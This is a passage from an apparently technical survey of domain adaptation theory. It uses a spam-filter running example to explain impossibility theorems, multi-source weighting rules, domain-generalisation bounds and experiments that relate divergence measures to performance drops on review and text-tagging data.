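| Target error with ordinary training | 1 | 0 |
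| Target error with reweighting | 0 | 1 |

The learner sees the same data in both columns, so it cannot use them to decide whether to reweight. Reweighting removes the distance in both cases, but the joint error falls to 0 in one and rises to 1 in the other. The same can happen with any method that chooses weights by distance alone.

Defenders of reweighting can object that this pair violates covariate shift, because the two users disagree about identical messages when the new user's mail is all legitimate, and that a learner that knew covariate shift to hold would be right to reweight. To extend the result to covariate shift, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues combine the pair with the interleaved points. They divide the range below 0.1 into a fine grid, on which the source user receives only the odd points and the new user only the even ones. Covariate shift then holds in both cases, and λ is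 still at most 0.2. The learner again cannot distinguish the two targets, and its errors on them again add up to 1. Replacing 0.1 and 0.3 with smaller numbers in the same proportion makes λ as small as one likes while the distance stays close to its maximum of 2, which proves the theorem about small λ.

If a learner has only source labels and unlabelled target data, a guarantee based on the distance and joint-error terms therefore needs both to be small. These requirements are not artefacts of the proof, and assuming covariate shift does not remove either requirement. But adaptation can still succeed when one of the terms is large, as it did with the low-score inbox, so other assumptions about the domains might support a guarantee in such cases.

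### Inboxes that overlap

One candidate is a limit on how rare the target's messages may be in the source. Let C be the smallest ratio of source to target probability over the new user's messages. If the source and target share a labelling rule, the target error is at most the source error divided by C, as noted earlier. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) concludes that a learner that knows a class of finite VC dimension containing a perfect source classifier can make its source error, and therefore its target error, arbitrarily small without any target data.

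The situation is much worse if the learner knows only that its class contains a perfect target classifier. For this case, Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the required sample grows without limit as the input space grows. As Ben-David states the theorem, for every finite set of N possible inputs there is a class with VC dimension 1 that defeats every learner with too little data. Even with covariate shift and C of at least 1/2, no learner can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

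s + t < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N ),

where s is the number of labelled source examples, t is the number of unlabelled target examples, and ε + δ is below 1/2. With ε = δ = 0.1 and messages described by 50 yes-or-no features, the learner needs at least 26 million examples. With 100 features it needs about 870 trillion.

A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the source user receives N possible messages equally often and regards a random half of them as spam. The new user agrees with every label but receives only the spam half or only the legitimate half, so C is 1/2. The class contains two filters, one that flags everything and one that flags nothing, and one of them is perfect for the new user. To tell which, the learner essentially has to find an unmarked target message that is identical to a marked source message. With s source messages and t target messages, the expected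 number of such matches is st/N. If N is a million, 1,000 source and 1,000 target messages give one match on average, and so do 100 source and 10,000 target messages.

Unlabelled data can therefore replace labelled data here. Ben-David and Urner describe settings where most of the large sample can be unlabelled target examples, while the number of labelled source examples depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

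The Ben-David bound also gives no useful guarantee in this example. The two filters disagree on every message, so the HΔH-divergence is 0. But each is wrong on half of the source user's mail, so λ is 1/2, and the bound on the target error is 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1.

A positive result by Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner adds the assumption that similar messages usually have the same label. Their learner gives each target message the label of the nearest marked source message. Suppose each message has k features with values between 0 and 1, and the source gives each region in a suitable collection at least C times its target probability. Let φ(L) limit the probability that a random message has a differently labelled message within a distance of 1/L. With m labelled source examples, Ben-David gives the following limit on the average target error under covariate shift:

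2 · opt + φ(L) + (4L√k / C) · m^(−1/(k+1)),

where opt is the lowest target error that any classifier can reach.

The limit contains neither λ nor the number of possible inputs, and the method needs no unlabelled data. But the required sample grows very quickly with the number of features. Suppose there is no label noise, spam and legitimate messages are at least 0.1 apart (so L = 10 and φ(L) = 0), and C is 1/2. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 then requires 640,000 marked messages with one feature and 1.4 billion with two. Halving C multiplies the required number by 2^(k+1). A larger sample can therefore make up for poor overlap, but the guarantee is practical only for inputs with very few features.

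The nearest-neighbour rule may also be too slow or too hard to interpret for everyday use. Ben-David describes a remedy in which the learner uses the rule to label the target's unlabelled mail, then trains a simpler classifier, such as a linear one, on the newly labelled mail. In some cases this step requires target data, because many linear classifiers do equally well on the source and the learner can't otherwise tell which of them suits the new user.

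### Many sources, with nobody to say which are good

With many sources, the learner must also work out which ones to use. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) proved that this can be impossible even when the same classifier is best for every source and the target.

A source's transfer exponent ρ measures how useful it is. A source has transfer exponent ρ if every classifier's excess target error is at most a constant times the 1/ρ power of its excess source error. With ρ = 1, source examples are as useful as target examples, up to a constant. With ρ = 2, n source examples are only about as useful as √n target examples.

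This measure, ρ, differs between the two inboxes that received the same bound in the earlier example. For the low-score inbox, which contains the boundary between spam and legitimate mail, ρ is 1 because the excess target error is at most 5.5 times the excess source error. For the high-score inbox, ρ is infinite because a filter can be perfect on that inbox and still be wrong on 45 per cent of the new user's mail.

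The theorem also involves a number β between 0 and 1 that describes label noise. With m examples from a single domain, the best achievable excess error is of order m^(−1/(2−β)), which is 1/m for low noise (β = 1) and 1/√m in the worst case (β = 0). Suppose β is below 1, each source has fewer than 2/β − 1 examples, and there are enough sources. Then for every learner that knows nothing about the sources, there is a set of sources on which its excess target error is no lower, up to a constant, than the best achievable from the target's labelled examples alone. Without target labels, the excess error does not approach 0 however many sources there are. But a learner that knows how the sources rank by transfer exponent can bring it below any chosen level.

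A simplified version of their construction shows how noisy sources can outweigh good ones. Suppose the only open question is whether a certain newsletter is spam. Each of 100 good sources has one copy of the newsletter, correctly labelled. There are also 100 million noisy sources with one message each. Each of these messages has a 1 per cent chance of being the newsletter, and its label is correct barely more than half the time. The noisy sources therefore supply about a million copies of the newsletter. By chance, the numbers of "spam" and "legitimate" labels on those copies typically differ by about 1,000, far more than the 100 correct labels from the good sources. A learner that follows the majority is wrong about 46 per cent of the time, but if it knew which sources were good, one message from any of them would be enough.

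More messages per source make the good sources easier to recognise. If every source has two messages, a good source supplies two newsletters with the same label. A noisy source does so with probability 1 in 20,000, so hiding the good sources takes about 200 times as many noisy ones as with one message each. The number of sources the construction needs therefore grows exponentially with the number of examples per source. The condition on β also limits the theorem to at most two examples per source when β = 0.5, and at most 18 when β = 0.1.

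Hanneke and Kpotufe also identify cases where the learner can do well. Pooling all the data is nearly optimal when noise is low (β = 1), and pooling also works if a fixed fraction of the examples comes from good sources. If the learner knows the ranking, it can pool the best source with the next best, then add the third, and so on. For each pool it keeps the classifiers whose training error is close to the lowest, and returns one that it kept for every pool. Knowing the ranking reduces the number of pools to consider from more than 2^N to N + 1 for N sources. The ranking need not be exact, because mistakes matter mainly when they move a source across the cut-off between useful and harmful sources.

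They left open whether many examples per source would remove the problem. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, proved that they would not. In their construction the good sources are noisy too, so even a large sample from each does not identify them. The result holds for any number n of examples per source, but only with at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) sources. For β = 0.5 and ten examples per source, that is ten billion sources, of which about 4.6 million are good.

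Not knowing which sources are good does less harm here than in the 2020 theorem, because the excess error still falls as sources are added, at a rate of (n√N)^(−1/(2−β)). In the example with ten billion sources, a learner that knew the good ones could guarantee an excess error about 13 times lower, ignoring constants. Without that knowledge, pooling all the sources is close to the best possible method in this construction. Hanneke and Xu also give another construction in which pooling fails badly and a different method succeeds.

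These two theorems have little bearing on a provider with a few dozen users and thousands of messages from each. Hanneke and Xu note that pooling is nearly optimal when the number of sources is at most a power of the logarithm of n, provided that all domains share the same best classifier. The case between this limit and an exponential number of sources is an open problem.

Chakraborty and Maity proved that two sources can cause a loss in parameter estimation, where the domains need not share the same best parameters. They also showed that, for a model with d parameters, n₀ target examples and n examples per source, a learner can match the ideal one if the number of sources is at most of order min(d, √(dn₀/n)), but not if it is much larger than min(d, dn₀/n). With 1,600 parameters, 500 target examples and 5,000 examples per source, these limits are of order 13 and 160, far from the exponential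 numbers in the classification theorems. As in classification, knowing the order of the sources reduces the loss.

### Worst cases and average cases

Each impossibility result in this section shows that for every learner, there is some case on which it does badly. The results don't establish how often such cases occur, so they aren't evidence that adaptation usually fails. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues write that adaptation clearly "works in practice", and they see the challenge as finding assumptions that explain why.

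Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analyses give too much importance to hard but rare cases. They assume covariate shift and replace the worst case with an average over possible combinations of source inputs, target inputs and labelling rule, whose probability distribution the learner knows. The best learner gives each target input its most probable label given the data. They measure a problem's difficulty by the average entropy of a target input's label, meaning how uncertain the label remains once the learner has seen the data, and prove that this entropy sets a lower limit on every learner's error.

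In the interleaved-points example, if the agreeing and the disagreeing user are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels, and no learner can have an average error below 0.5. If 90 per cent of new users are agreeing users, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and a learner that predicts from the source labels has an average error of about 0.1. The marked and unmarked messages are the same in both cases, so the provider would have to get the 90 per cent figure from other data, such as mail that earlier users marked.

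## Theorems that rest on other assumptions about the sources

Other theorems assume different knowledge, such as each source's full input distribution or how domains can change, instead of a small distance and a small joint error. Some of them guarantee a low target error where the Ben-David bound is vacuous.

### A vote among source classifiers

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (2008), consider a learner that receives no labelled data. For each source j, it receives the input distribution Dⱼ and a classifier hⱼ whose error on that source is at most ε. This can happen in speech recognition, where developers often keep a trained model but not the hundreds of gigabytes of recordings used to train it. Mansour and colleagues assume that all domains share one labelling function f and that the target is a mixture of the sources, D_T = Σⱼ μⱼDⱼ.

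An obvious method is a weighted vote in which each classifier's weight stays fixed across messages. Suppose one source user receives only newsletters, all spam, and another receives only invoices, all legitimate. The first user's filter flags everything and the second user's flags nothing, so each makes no errors on its own user's messages. The new user receives newsletters and invoices in equal numbers. If the first filter has weight z and the second has weight 1 − z, the vote gives every message a spam score of z. Its error is 1 − z on newsletters and z on invoices, which averages 1/2 for every z. Rounding the score doesn't help, because the vote then flags either everything or nothing.

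The distribution-weighted rule lets the weights depend on the message:

h_z(x) = Σⱼ [ zⱼDⱼ(x) / Σᵢ zᵢDᵢ(x) ] · hⱼ(x).

The fraction in brackets is the probability that x came from source j if the sources mix in proportions z. In the example, a newsletter can only have come from the first user, so the rule uses that user's filter. It uses the other filter on invoices and makes no errors. If H contains only these two filters, Theorems 4 and 5 cannot guarantee an error below 1/2, because they compare the learner with the best single classifier in H, and the combined rule is not in H.

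If the learner knows the mixture weights μ, it can set z = μ. The sum in the denominator is then D_T(x), which cancels when we average over the target's messages:

ε_T(h_μ) ≤ Σₓ D_T(x) Σⱼ [ μⱼDⱼ(x) / D_T(x) ] · |hⱼ(x) − f(x)| = Σⱼ μⱼ εⱼ(hⱼ) ≤ ε.

This limit contains no distance, joint error or VC dimension.

### One rule for every mixture

If the learner doesn't know μ, equal weights z guarantee only that the error is at most Nε for N sources, and in some cases the error does grow in proportion to N. In an example with two sources, the first user's mail is 10 per cent bulletins and 90 per cent offers, and the second user's is 10 per cent offers and 90 per cent invoices. The first filter is wrong only on bulletins and the second only on offers, so each has a home error of 0.1. If the new user's mail has the same distribution as the first user's, the rule with equal weights is wrong on all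 bulletins, which adds 0.1 to its error. On offers it gives the second filter a weight of 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1, which adds another 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.19.

With z = (0.99, 0.01), the error is 0.101 on the first user's mail and 0.0001 on the second's. The error on a mixture of the two is the average of these errors, weighted by each user's share of the mixture, so it never exceeds 0.101.

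Mansour and colleagues prove that such weights always exist. For any labelling function f and any δ > 0, some z gives the rule, with a slight smoothing, an error of at most ε + δ on every mixture of the sources. The proof has three steps:

1. Define a map that takes a set of weights z to new weights proportional to zⱼεⱼ(h_z) plus a small constant. The smoothing makes this map continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some z unchanged.
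2. At this z, no source's error exceeds the z-weighted average of the source errors by more than a small margin.
3. That average is the error of h_z on the mixture with weights z, which is at most about ε by the calculation for known weights. The error on every single source, and so on every mixture, is therefore at most about ε.

The right z depends on the labelling function f. If the learner wants one z that works for every labelling function consistent with the source errors, Mansour and colleagues can guarantee only an error of at most 3ε, because two such functions can differ on up to 2ε of a mixture's messages.

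### Targets outside the mixtures

In 2009 Mansour and colleagues extended the guarantee to other targets with the same labelling function. Let R be the smallest Rényi divergence of order r > 1 from the target to any mixture of the sources. For losses between 0 and 1, the error of the rule is at most

( 2^R · (ε + δ) )^((r−1)/r).

For r = 2 this is the square root of the average ratio times ε + δ, and as r goes to infinity it becomes the largest ratio times ε + δ.

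They also show that the limit is nearly as low as it can be. In the earlier example with an average ratio of 1.4 and a source error of 0.01, the limit was about 0.12, and some target within that divergence has an error of 0.06. For an average ratio of 10, the limit is 0.32 and some target has an error of 0.30.

An experiment with artificial data illustrates the extension. Four unit-variance Gaussians are centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and a point's label is the sign of the product of its coordinates. One source mixes the first three Gaussians equally, the other mixes the first, third and fourth equally, and the target mixes all four equally. No mixture of the sources equals the target, but an equal mixture comes close, with shares of 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6 where the target has 1/4 each. The largest ratio of target share to mixture share is 1.5, so the target error of a suitable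 rule is at most about 1.5 times the source error.

Mansour and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each source. On the target, each classifier misclassified all points in at least one quadrant, which contains a quarter of the data. The distribution-weighted rule avoids this because it relies mostly on the first classifier in the quadrant that the second source lacks, and mostly on the second classifier in the quadrant that the first source lacks. Over 100 random data sets, the error varied with the weights z in the same way as the Rényi divergence did.

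The learner rarely knows the distributions Dⱼ exactly. If every estimated probability is within a factor of 2 of the true one in either direction, the limit with the largest ratio rises at most fourfold. Estimates this accurate are hard to get for messages with 1,600 word counts, and the Ben-David bound does not require them. Mansour and colleagues allow for disagreement about labels by adding a term Nκ, where each source's labelling function differs from the target's by at most κ on the target's messages. With three sources and κ = 0.05, this term is 0.15.

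### Computing the weights

Brouwer's theorem shows that good weights exist but does not provide a way to find them. In their 2008 experiments, Mansour and colleagues used the target's true mixture weights. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017) point out in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* that, in the worst case, any general method that finds Brouwer fixed points by evaluating the function needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of sources.

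They therefore searched for z by minimising the amount by which the worst source's loss exceeds the z-weighted average loss. For the squared loss, this excess is a difference of two convex functions of z. The algorithm replaces the second function with a linear approximation at the current z, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. It may stop at a z that is not the best one, but the learner can check the result because the smallest possible excess is known to be close to zero. On a variant of the four-Gaussian data, the algorithm reduced the excess to zero from every starting point they tried.

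Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, extended the method to the log-loss, which most neural classifiers use. They also proved a version that allows sources to label the same input differently. This version weights each classifier's probability for a label by how likely its source is to produce the input with that label, so it requires each source's distribution over labelled examples.

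They tested the rule on three collections of digit images: photographs of house numbers and the handwritten digits of MNIST and USPS. Each source had its own network, and 200 labelled images per source were enough to find z. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | House numbers | MNIST | USPS | All three test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House-number network | 92.3 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 84.2 |
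| Equal vote of the three networks | 75.7 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 80.7 |
| Distribution-weighted rule | 91.4 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| One network trained on all sources | 90.9 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 93.3 |

The rule performs as well as a network trained on the pooled data, even though it combines the classifiers without access to those data. On a mixture of product reviews from four departments, its mean squared error in predicting star ratings was 1.61, compared with 1.74 for an equal vote and 1.82 for a method that reweights training data to match unlabelled target reviews. All these targets are sources or mixtures of sources, so the theorem's main assumption holds by design. The tests show that rough density estimates can suffice, but they do not measure how the rule performs on a new kind of image or product.

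### The same inputs with different labels

The distribution-weighted rule handles users who receive different mail and agree about it. Crammer and colleagues treat the opposite case, in which all users receive the same distribution of messages but label them differently. Let Δⱼ be a known upper limit on the fraction of messages that user j and the new user label differently. Number the users in order of Δⱼ, starting with the new user if that user has marked any messages. The learner trains on the first k users and counts every message equally. With n messages in total from these users, nⱼ of them from user j, and N users overall, the resulting classifier satisfies

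ε_T(ĥ_k) ≤ ε_T(h*_T) + 2 Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) Δⱼ + √( 32 · (d ln(2en/d) + ln(8N/δ)) / n ).

This holds for all k at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the learner can choose the k with the lowest limit. Suppose the filters are thresholds, δ is 0.05, and the new user has marked 500 messages. Two other users have marked 10,000 each, and they disagree with the new user on 5 and 30 per cent of messages respectively. The second and third terms add up to 0.95 for the new user's messages alone, 0.32 with the first of the other users, and 0.51 with both, so the learner should add only the first.

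Theorem 4 takes nearly the same form as Crammer and colleagues' bound when all distances are zero and the source weights equal the sample shares, but its label term contains the joint errors λⱼ instead of the disagreements. By the triangle inequality, λⱼ is at least as large as the true disagreement between the two users and exceeds it by at most twice the best target error. So if the learner knows the disagreements exactly, Crammer and colleagues' label term is never larger than Theorem 4's. If the users agree on every message and the best filter is wrong on 10 per cent of them, λⱼ is 0.2, so the label term is 0.4 in Theorem 4 and zero in Crammer and colleagues' bound.

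In return, the learner must know how far the users disagree. Crammer and colleagues suggest estimating this from items that both users have labelled, such as films that two people have both rated. To estimate the disagreement of every pair among N users to within t, each pair needs

(2 ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2t²)

shared items. For 100 users, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 645 items per pair, however rich the class of classifiers is. A new user who has marked nothing shares no labelled items with anyone, so the method fails in exactly the case where the joint error is unknown.

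In a simulation with 30 linear classifiers in 15 dimensions and about eight examples each, test error fell and then rose as the learner added increasingly distant sources. Crammer and colleagues report that their bound predicted the best set of sources quite well. But they had replaced its constant √32, about 5.7, with values between 0.25 and 0.71, so the result supports the bound's shape but not its size.

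### Targets that supply no data

Sometimes the provider must ship a filter before the new user has received any mail. Without even unlabelled target data, the learner cannot estimate the distance from any source to the target. Albuquerque and colleagues proposed a bound for this problem, which researchers call domain generalisation. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, restate it in a more general form. Let M be the convex hull of the sources, meaning the set of all their mixtures. For any fixed source weights α and every classifier h in H,

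ε_T(h) ≤ Σⱼ αⱼ(εⱼ(h) + λⱼ) + ½ min_{S in M} d_HΔH(S, D_T) + ½ max_{i,j} d_HΔH(Dᵢ, Dⱼ).

The proof starts from the weighted sum of the one-source bounds, which contains the distance from each source to the target. It then bounds each distance by the distance from the source to S, the mixture closest to the target, plus the distance from S to the target. The distance from the source to S is at most the largest distance between two sources.

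Splitting the distance can only raise the limit, so this bound is no tighter than the weighted sum of one-source bounds, but it separates a distance that the learner can estimate in advance from one that it cannot. The increase can be large. In the earlier example with a low-score inbox (0 to 1) and a high-score inbox (1 to 2), the distance between the sources is 2, so the last term is 1 and the bound is vacuous for every target. Yet for a new user whose scores are uniform from 0 to 2, the distance term in the mixture theorem is zero.

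The provider cannot check beforehand that the target is near the convex hull, because the minimum in the bound depends on D_T. With the same source data, another new user might receive only messages that score from 2 to 3, and this user's distance from every mixture of the two inboxes is 2. The provider could not find out which user will arrive by collecting more labelled mail from the two sources. Once the new user's unlabelled mail arrives, the provider can estimate the distance, but can then use the tighter one-source bounds directly.

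Sicilia and colleagues show that the set M can extend beyond the convex hull to include every distribution whose distance from each source is at most the largest distance between two sources. For example, a uniform distribution from 1 to 3 is not a mixture of uniform distributions from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, but it belongs to this larger set. The last term limits how much this helps. If some classifiers in H separate two of the sources perfectly, the larger set contains every possible distribution, but the last term is then 1.

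A popular training method learns features that make the sources hard to tell apart. This lowers the last term of the bound, but as the sources move together, the set M shrinks, and the target may end up further from it. Adding varied sources enlarges M but can raise the largest distance between sources.

### A bound with measurable label differences

The joint error measures the difference between two users' labels only indirectly, through a minimum over H. Comparing their labels for identical messages would be more direct, but it is meaningless for messages that only one of them receives. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, compare labels for similar messages instead.

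They use optimal transport, which pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. A small penalty on concentrated pairings makes the solution unique. Let S_in be the resulting cost and S_lab the average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L_h L′ · S_in + L · S_lab.

Here L_h limits how fast the model's output changes with its input, L′ limits how fast the loss changes with the output, and L limits how fast the loss changes with the label. Moving from a source input to its partner changes the loss by at most L_h L′ times the distance between them, plus L times the difference in labels. Averaging over the pairs gives the bound. It covers regression, noisy labels and many loss functions, and has no joint-error term. Chen and Xia state it for one source, which could be a weighted mixture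 of several.

If we rescale the 2,000 interleaved scores from the impossibility proof to lie between 0 and 1, and pair each odd score with the next even one, S_in is 0.0005 without the penalty. With the absolute error as the loss, S_lab is 0 for the new user who agrees with the source and 1 for the one who disagrees. A filter that flags nothing has L_h = 0, so the bound equals the target error for both users, 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The Ben-David bound also distinguishes these users, through λ.

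Chen and Xia call their terms estimable, but estimating S_lab requires comparing source labels with target labels, and a provider who has those target labels could count the filter's mistakes directly. The bound is therefore more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one before target data is labelled, because it separates the effect of different inputs from that of different labels. It also requires a model whose output changes gradually. For a threshold filter that jumps from 0 to 1, L_h is infinite and the bound is vacuous, while the Ben-David bound still applies.

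S_in is also hard to estimate when there are many features. With d features, the usual estimate is too high by an amount that shrinks only as the −1/d power of the sample size, so halving the excess with 20 features takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia reduce this excess by splitting each sample in half and subtracting the apparent distance between halves of the same sample. They tested the method on the stability of mutated enzymes, with the largest enzyme family as the source and 179 others as targets. Most test errors were slightly below the estimated bound, which was much closer to them than the guarantees calculated in earlier sections.

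### Identifying the target's labels from causal structure

With stronger assumptions about how domains change, unlabelled target data can reveal the target's labelling rule. The height example is a simple case. In the training data, 33 per cent of people are taller than 170 cm, compared with 50 per cent in the target population. Suppose the learner knows that only the share of men differs, and not the heights of men or women. About 84 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women are taller than 170 cm, so the target's share of men p must satisfy

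0.84p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.5.

Hence p is 0.5, and the learner can move its boundary to 170 cm, the best possible threshold, without a single target label.

Ng and colleagues generalise this reasoning to changes almost anywhere in the process that generates the data. They assume that hidden variables determine each input through an unknown but reversible function, and that the same causal graph connects these variables and the label in every domain. The strength and form of each causal link may change. Three groups of hidden variables matter for predicting the label: its causes (parents), its effects (children), and the other causes of those effects (spouses). If the label is whether a picture shows a horse, the animal's defining features are parents and a saddle is a child. The probability of label c for an input is proportional to

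P(children | c, spouses) · P(c | parents).

First, Ng and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the three groups from sufficiently varied sources, up to a reversible transformation of each group. The proof restricts which variables in different groups may be closely linked. Second, they assume that a few parameters describe all the changes in the children's distribution, and that there are enough sources to learn this family of possible changes. The learner then looks for the member of the family that reproduces the target's unlabelled data. If the distributions for different labels are linearly independent, only one solution fits, and it determines the target's label probabilities.

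This does not contradict the impossibility theorems. Ng and colleagues assume that every combination of hidden values has positive density in every domain, which rules out the interleaved scores. They also assume that the sources reveal how the target can differ. These assumptions let them identify the exact label probabilities in the limit of unlimited data, whereas the Ben-David bound gives only an upper limit on error. Unlike the Ben-David bound, their theorem does not cover finite samples, so it does not give the number of examples the learner needs.

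The requirement on the number of sources is harder to meet. For n hidden variables with m links between them, the first stage needs at least 2n + m + 1 sufficiently different domains, or 36 for ten variables and 15 links. Ng and colleagues report an average accuracy on Office-Home about one percentage point above the best earlier method, but each test used only three sources. Three domains are enough for at most one hidden variable, so the theorem does not explain the improvement.

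## Experiments that measure the terms of the bound

If the measurable terms of the Ben-David bound rank the sources correctly, a provider can use them to choose training data even when the bound itself is far too high. Experiments give moderate support to this use. If the bound is also low enough, the provider can use it to certify a filter before the new user has marked any mail. The bound is not low enough for this at realistic sample sizes, although newer bounds built on related ideas come much closer.

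### Amazon reviews

Blitzer and colleagues tested the theory in 2007 on product reviews from Amazon, and Ben-David and colleagues reported the test again in 2010 with a different estimate of the distance. The task was to predict whether a review was positive (four or five stars) or negative (one or two stars). The 2010 paper lists 1,600 labelled reviews and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled ones for each of five product types. The classifier was linear and used the counts of the 1,600 most frequent words and two-word phrases. The target was always apparel, and the source was books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen goods.

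Each training set combined reviews from one source with some labelled apparel reviews. For different weights α on the apparel reviews, the test error was compared with a simplified version of the bound,

f(α) = √( C · (α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S) ) + (1 − α)ζ,

where m_T and m_S are the numbers of labelled apparel and source reviews, C is 1,600 and ζ is the estimated distance. In 2007, ζ was one minus the average hinge loss of a linear classifier trained to tell the two product types apart. The hinge loss is a substitute for counting mistakes that also penalises correct answers with a low score. The estimate ζ is 0 when the classifier cannot separate the product types at all and 1 when it separates them perfectly by a clear margin.

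The table shows the 2007 distances. The last two columns come from the formula with 2,500 source reviews and 1,000 apparel reviews, as in the 2007 comparison of sources.

| Source | Estimated distance ζ | Best weight on apparel | f at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.780 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| DVDs | 0.715 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| Electronics | 0.447 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Kitchen goods | 0.336 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

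Several predictions held. More distant sources led to higher test error. Test error, like f, was roughly convex in the weight α, and the α that minimises f gave a low test error in every case. Adding labelled apparel reviews lowered the error and raised the best weight on apparel. Blitzer and colleagues used one value of C for all the curves, because choosing C separately for each curve would have let them choose where each minimum fell.

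This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only four sources and one target, a random ordering of the sources would be right one time in 24. Ben-David and colleagues also present the results as an illustration of the switch to target data alone. For DVDs, the formula puts that switch at 3,130 apparel reviews. The 2007 experiment came close but used at most 2,500, and with 2,500 reviews of each type the formula still gives DVDs 9 per cent of the weight.

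The simplified formula also differs from the theorem in ways that matter for its size:

- It leaves out the joint error λ.
- It replaces the HΔH-divergence with ζ, which is at most half the empirical H-divergence for samples of equal size. Clipping the classifier's score to between −1 and 1 can only lower the hinge loss, and one minus the clipped loss is at most the largest gap between the fractions of the two samples above some threshold.
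- It drops the error margin for the estimated distance on the grounds that the unlabelled samples are large. With 5,000 reviews of each type, that margin is 9.7, for a distance that cannot exceed 2.
- It drops the logarithm and the constants from the sampling term. For 3,500 reviews of equal weight, this lowers the term from 11.4 to 0.68.

Ben-David and colleagues say that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical guarantees and wanted to test the principles. They tested the principles for one source plus labelled target data. The experiment never combined several sources, so it did not show whether Theorem 4 or Theorem 5 gives good weights for them, or whether the distance from a mixture of sources predicts the error better than the distances from the separate sources do.

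### Correlations over many pairs of domains

Later studies compared the distance between domains with model performance for many more pairs of domains. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, tested twelve distance measures on 130 combinations of source, target and task. They trained DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, on one domain and recorded how far its performance dropped on another. The three tasks were tagging words with their part of speech, finding names in text, and classifying reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the drop in performance.

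| Measure | What it compares | Part of speech | Names | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | Error of a classifier that tells the domains apart | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Rényi divergence, order 0.99 | Word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Vocabulary overlap | Shared frequent words | −0.44 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
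| Wasserstein distance | Cost of moving one set of features onto the other | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, four versions | Averages of smooth functions of the features | 0.24 to 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.50 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| CORAL | Covariances of the features | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Cosine distance | Angle between feature vectors | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The proxy A-distance is the estimate 2(1 − 2e) from the section on measuring distance, so its row is the closest to a test of the bound's distance term. Its correlations are positive but moderate on all three tasks. If distances and drops were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that ranking two random pairs of domains by distance gives the right order two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing. For the word-frequency measures on reviews, the order would be right about three times in four. These correlations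 pool pairs with different targets, but a provider has to rank sources for one target, which may be easier or harder.

A moderate correlation is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit on the drop and can be far above the actual drop, as it was for the low-score inbox. The proxy A-distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why training on news and testing on web text gives different results from the reverse.

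The differences between the better measures are mostly too small to interpret. Eight domains give 56 ordered pairs for each of the first two tasks, and five give 20 for reviews. Even if the pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.45 over 56 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.11. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that no measure is best everywhere, and recommend the proxy A-distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also found that many texts were at least as close to another data set as to their own. A distance between two data sets therefore often averages over several kinds of text, some of which the data sets share.

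Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2020), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits*, studied only product and film reviews, from 16 domains, and found a different ranking of the measures. They trained a recurrent network on each domain, tested it on the others, and correlated the results with five distances between sentence features from a separate pretrained model. The strength of the correlation was 0.79 for cosine distance, 0.67 for Euclidean distance, 0.65 for a measure based on Fisher's linear discriminant, 0.59 for the maximum mean discrepancy and 0.39 for CORAL. They report that the proxy A-distance also did well on most of their tests, but they left it out of the comparison because it takes a lot of computation and a network cannot minimise it directly.

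Cosine distance was the best measure in one study and useless for reviews in the other, although the five review domains of Kashyap and colleagues come from the same collection. The studies differ in at least three ways that could explain this. Guo and colleagues measured the angle between the average feature vectors of two domains, while Kashyap and colleagues compared individual texts. The features came from different models. Guo and colleagues also correlated distance with accuracy on the target, which depends partly on how hard the target is, while Kashyap and colleagues used the drop in performance from source to target, which the bound limits. A provider who wants to rank sources by distance should therefore first test the measure and features on domains that already have labels.

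The results of Guo and colleagues also cast doubt on leaving out λ, the joint error, which is at least the sum of the lowest possible errors on the source and the target. When they trained and tested their network on the same domain, its error was 12.8 per cent for apparel, 11.9 for cameras, 18.6 for books and 26.2 for films. If no classifier in the class does much better, then with apparel as the target, λ is at least about 0.25 for cameras, 0.31 for books and 0.39 for films. These values are too large to ignore in a guarantee, and they differ enough to affect a ranking of the sources.

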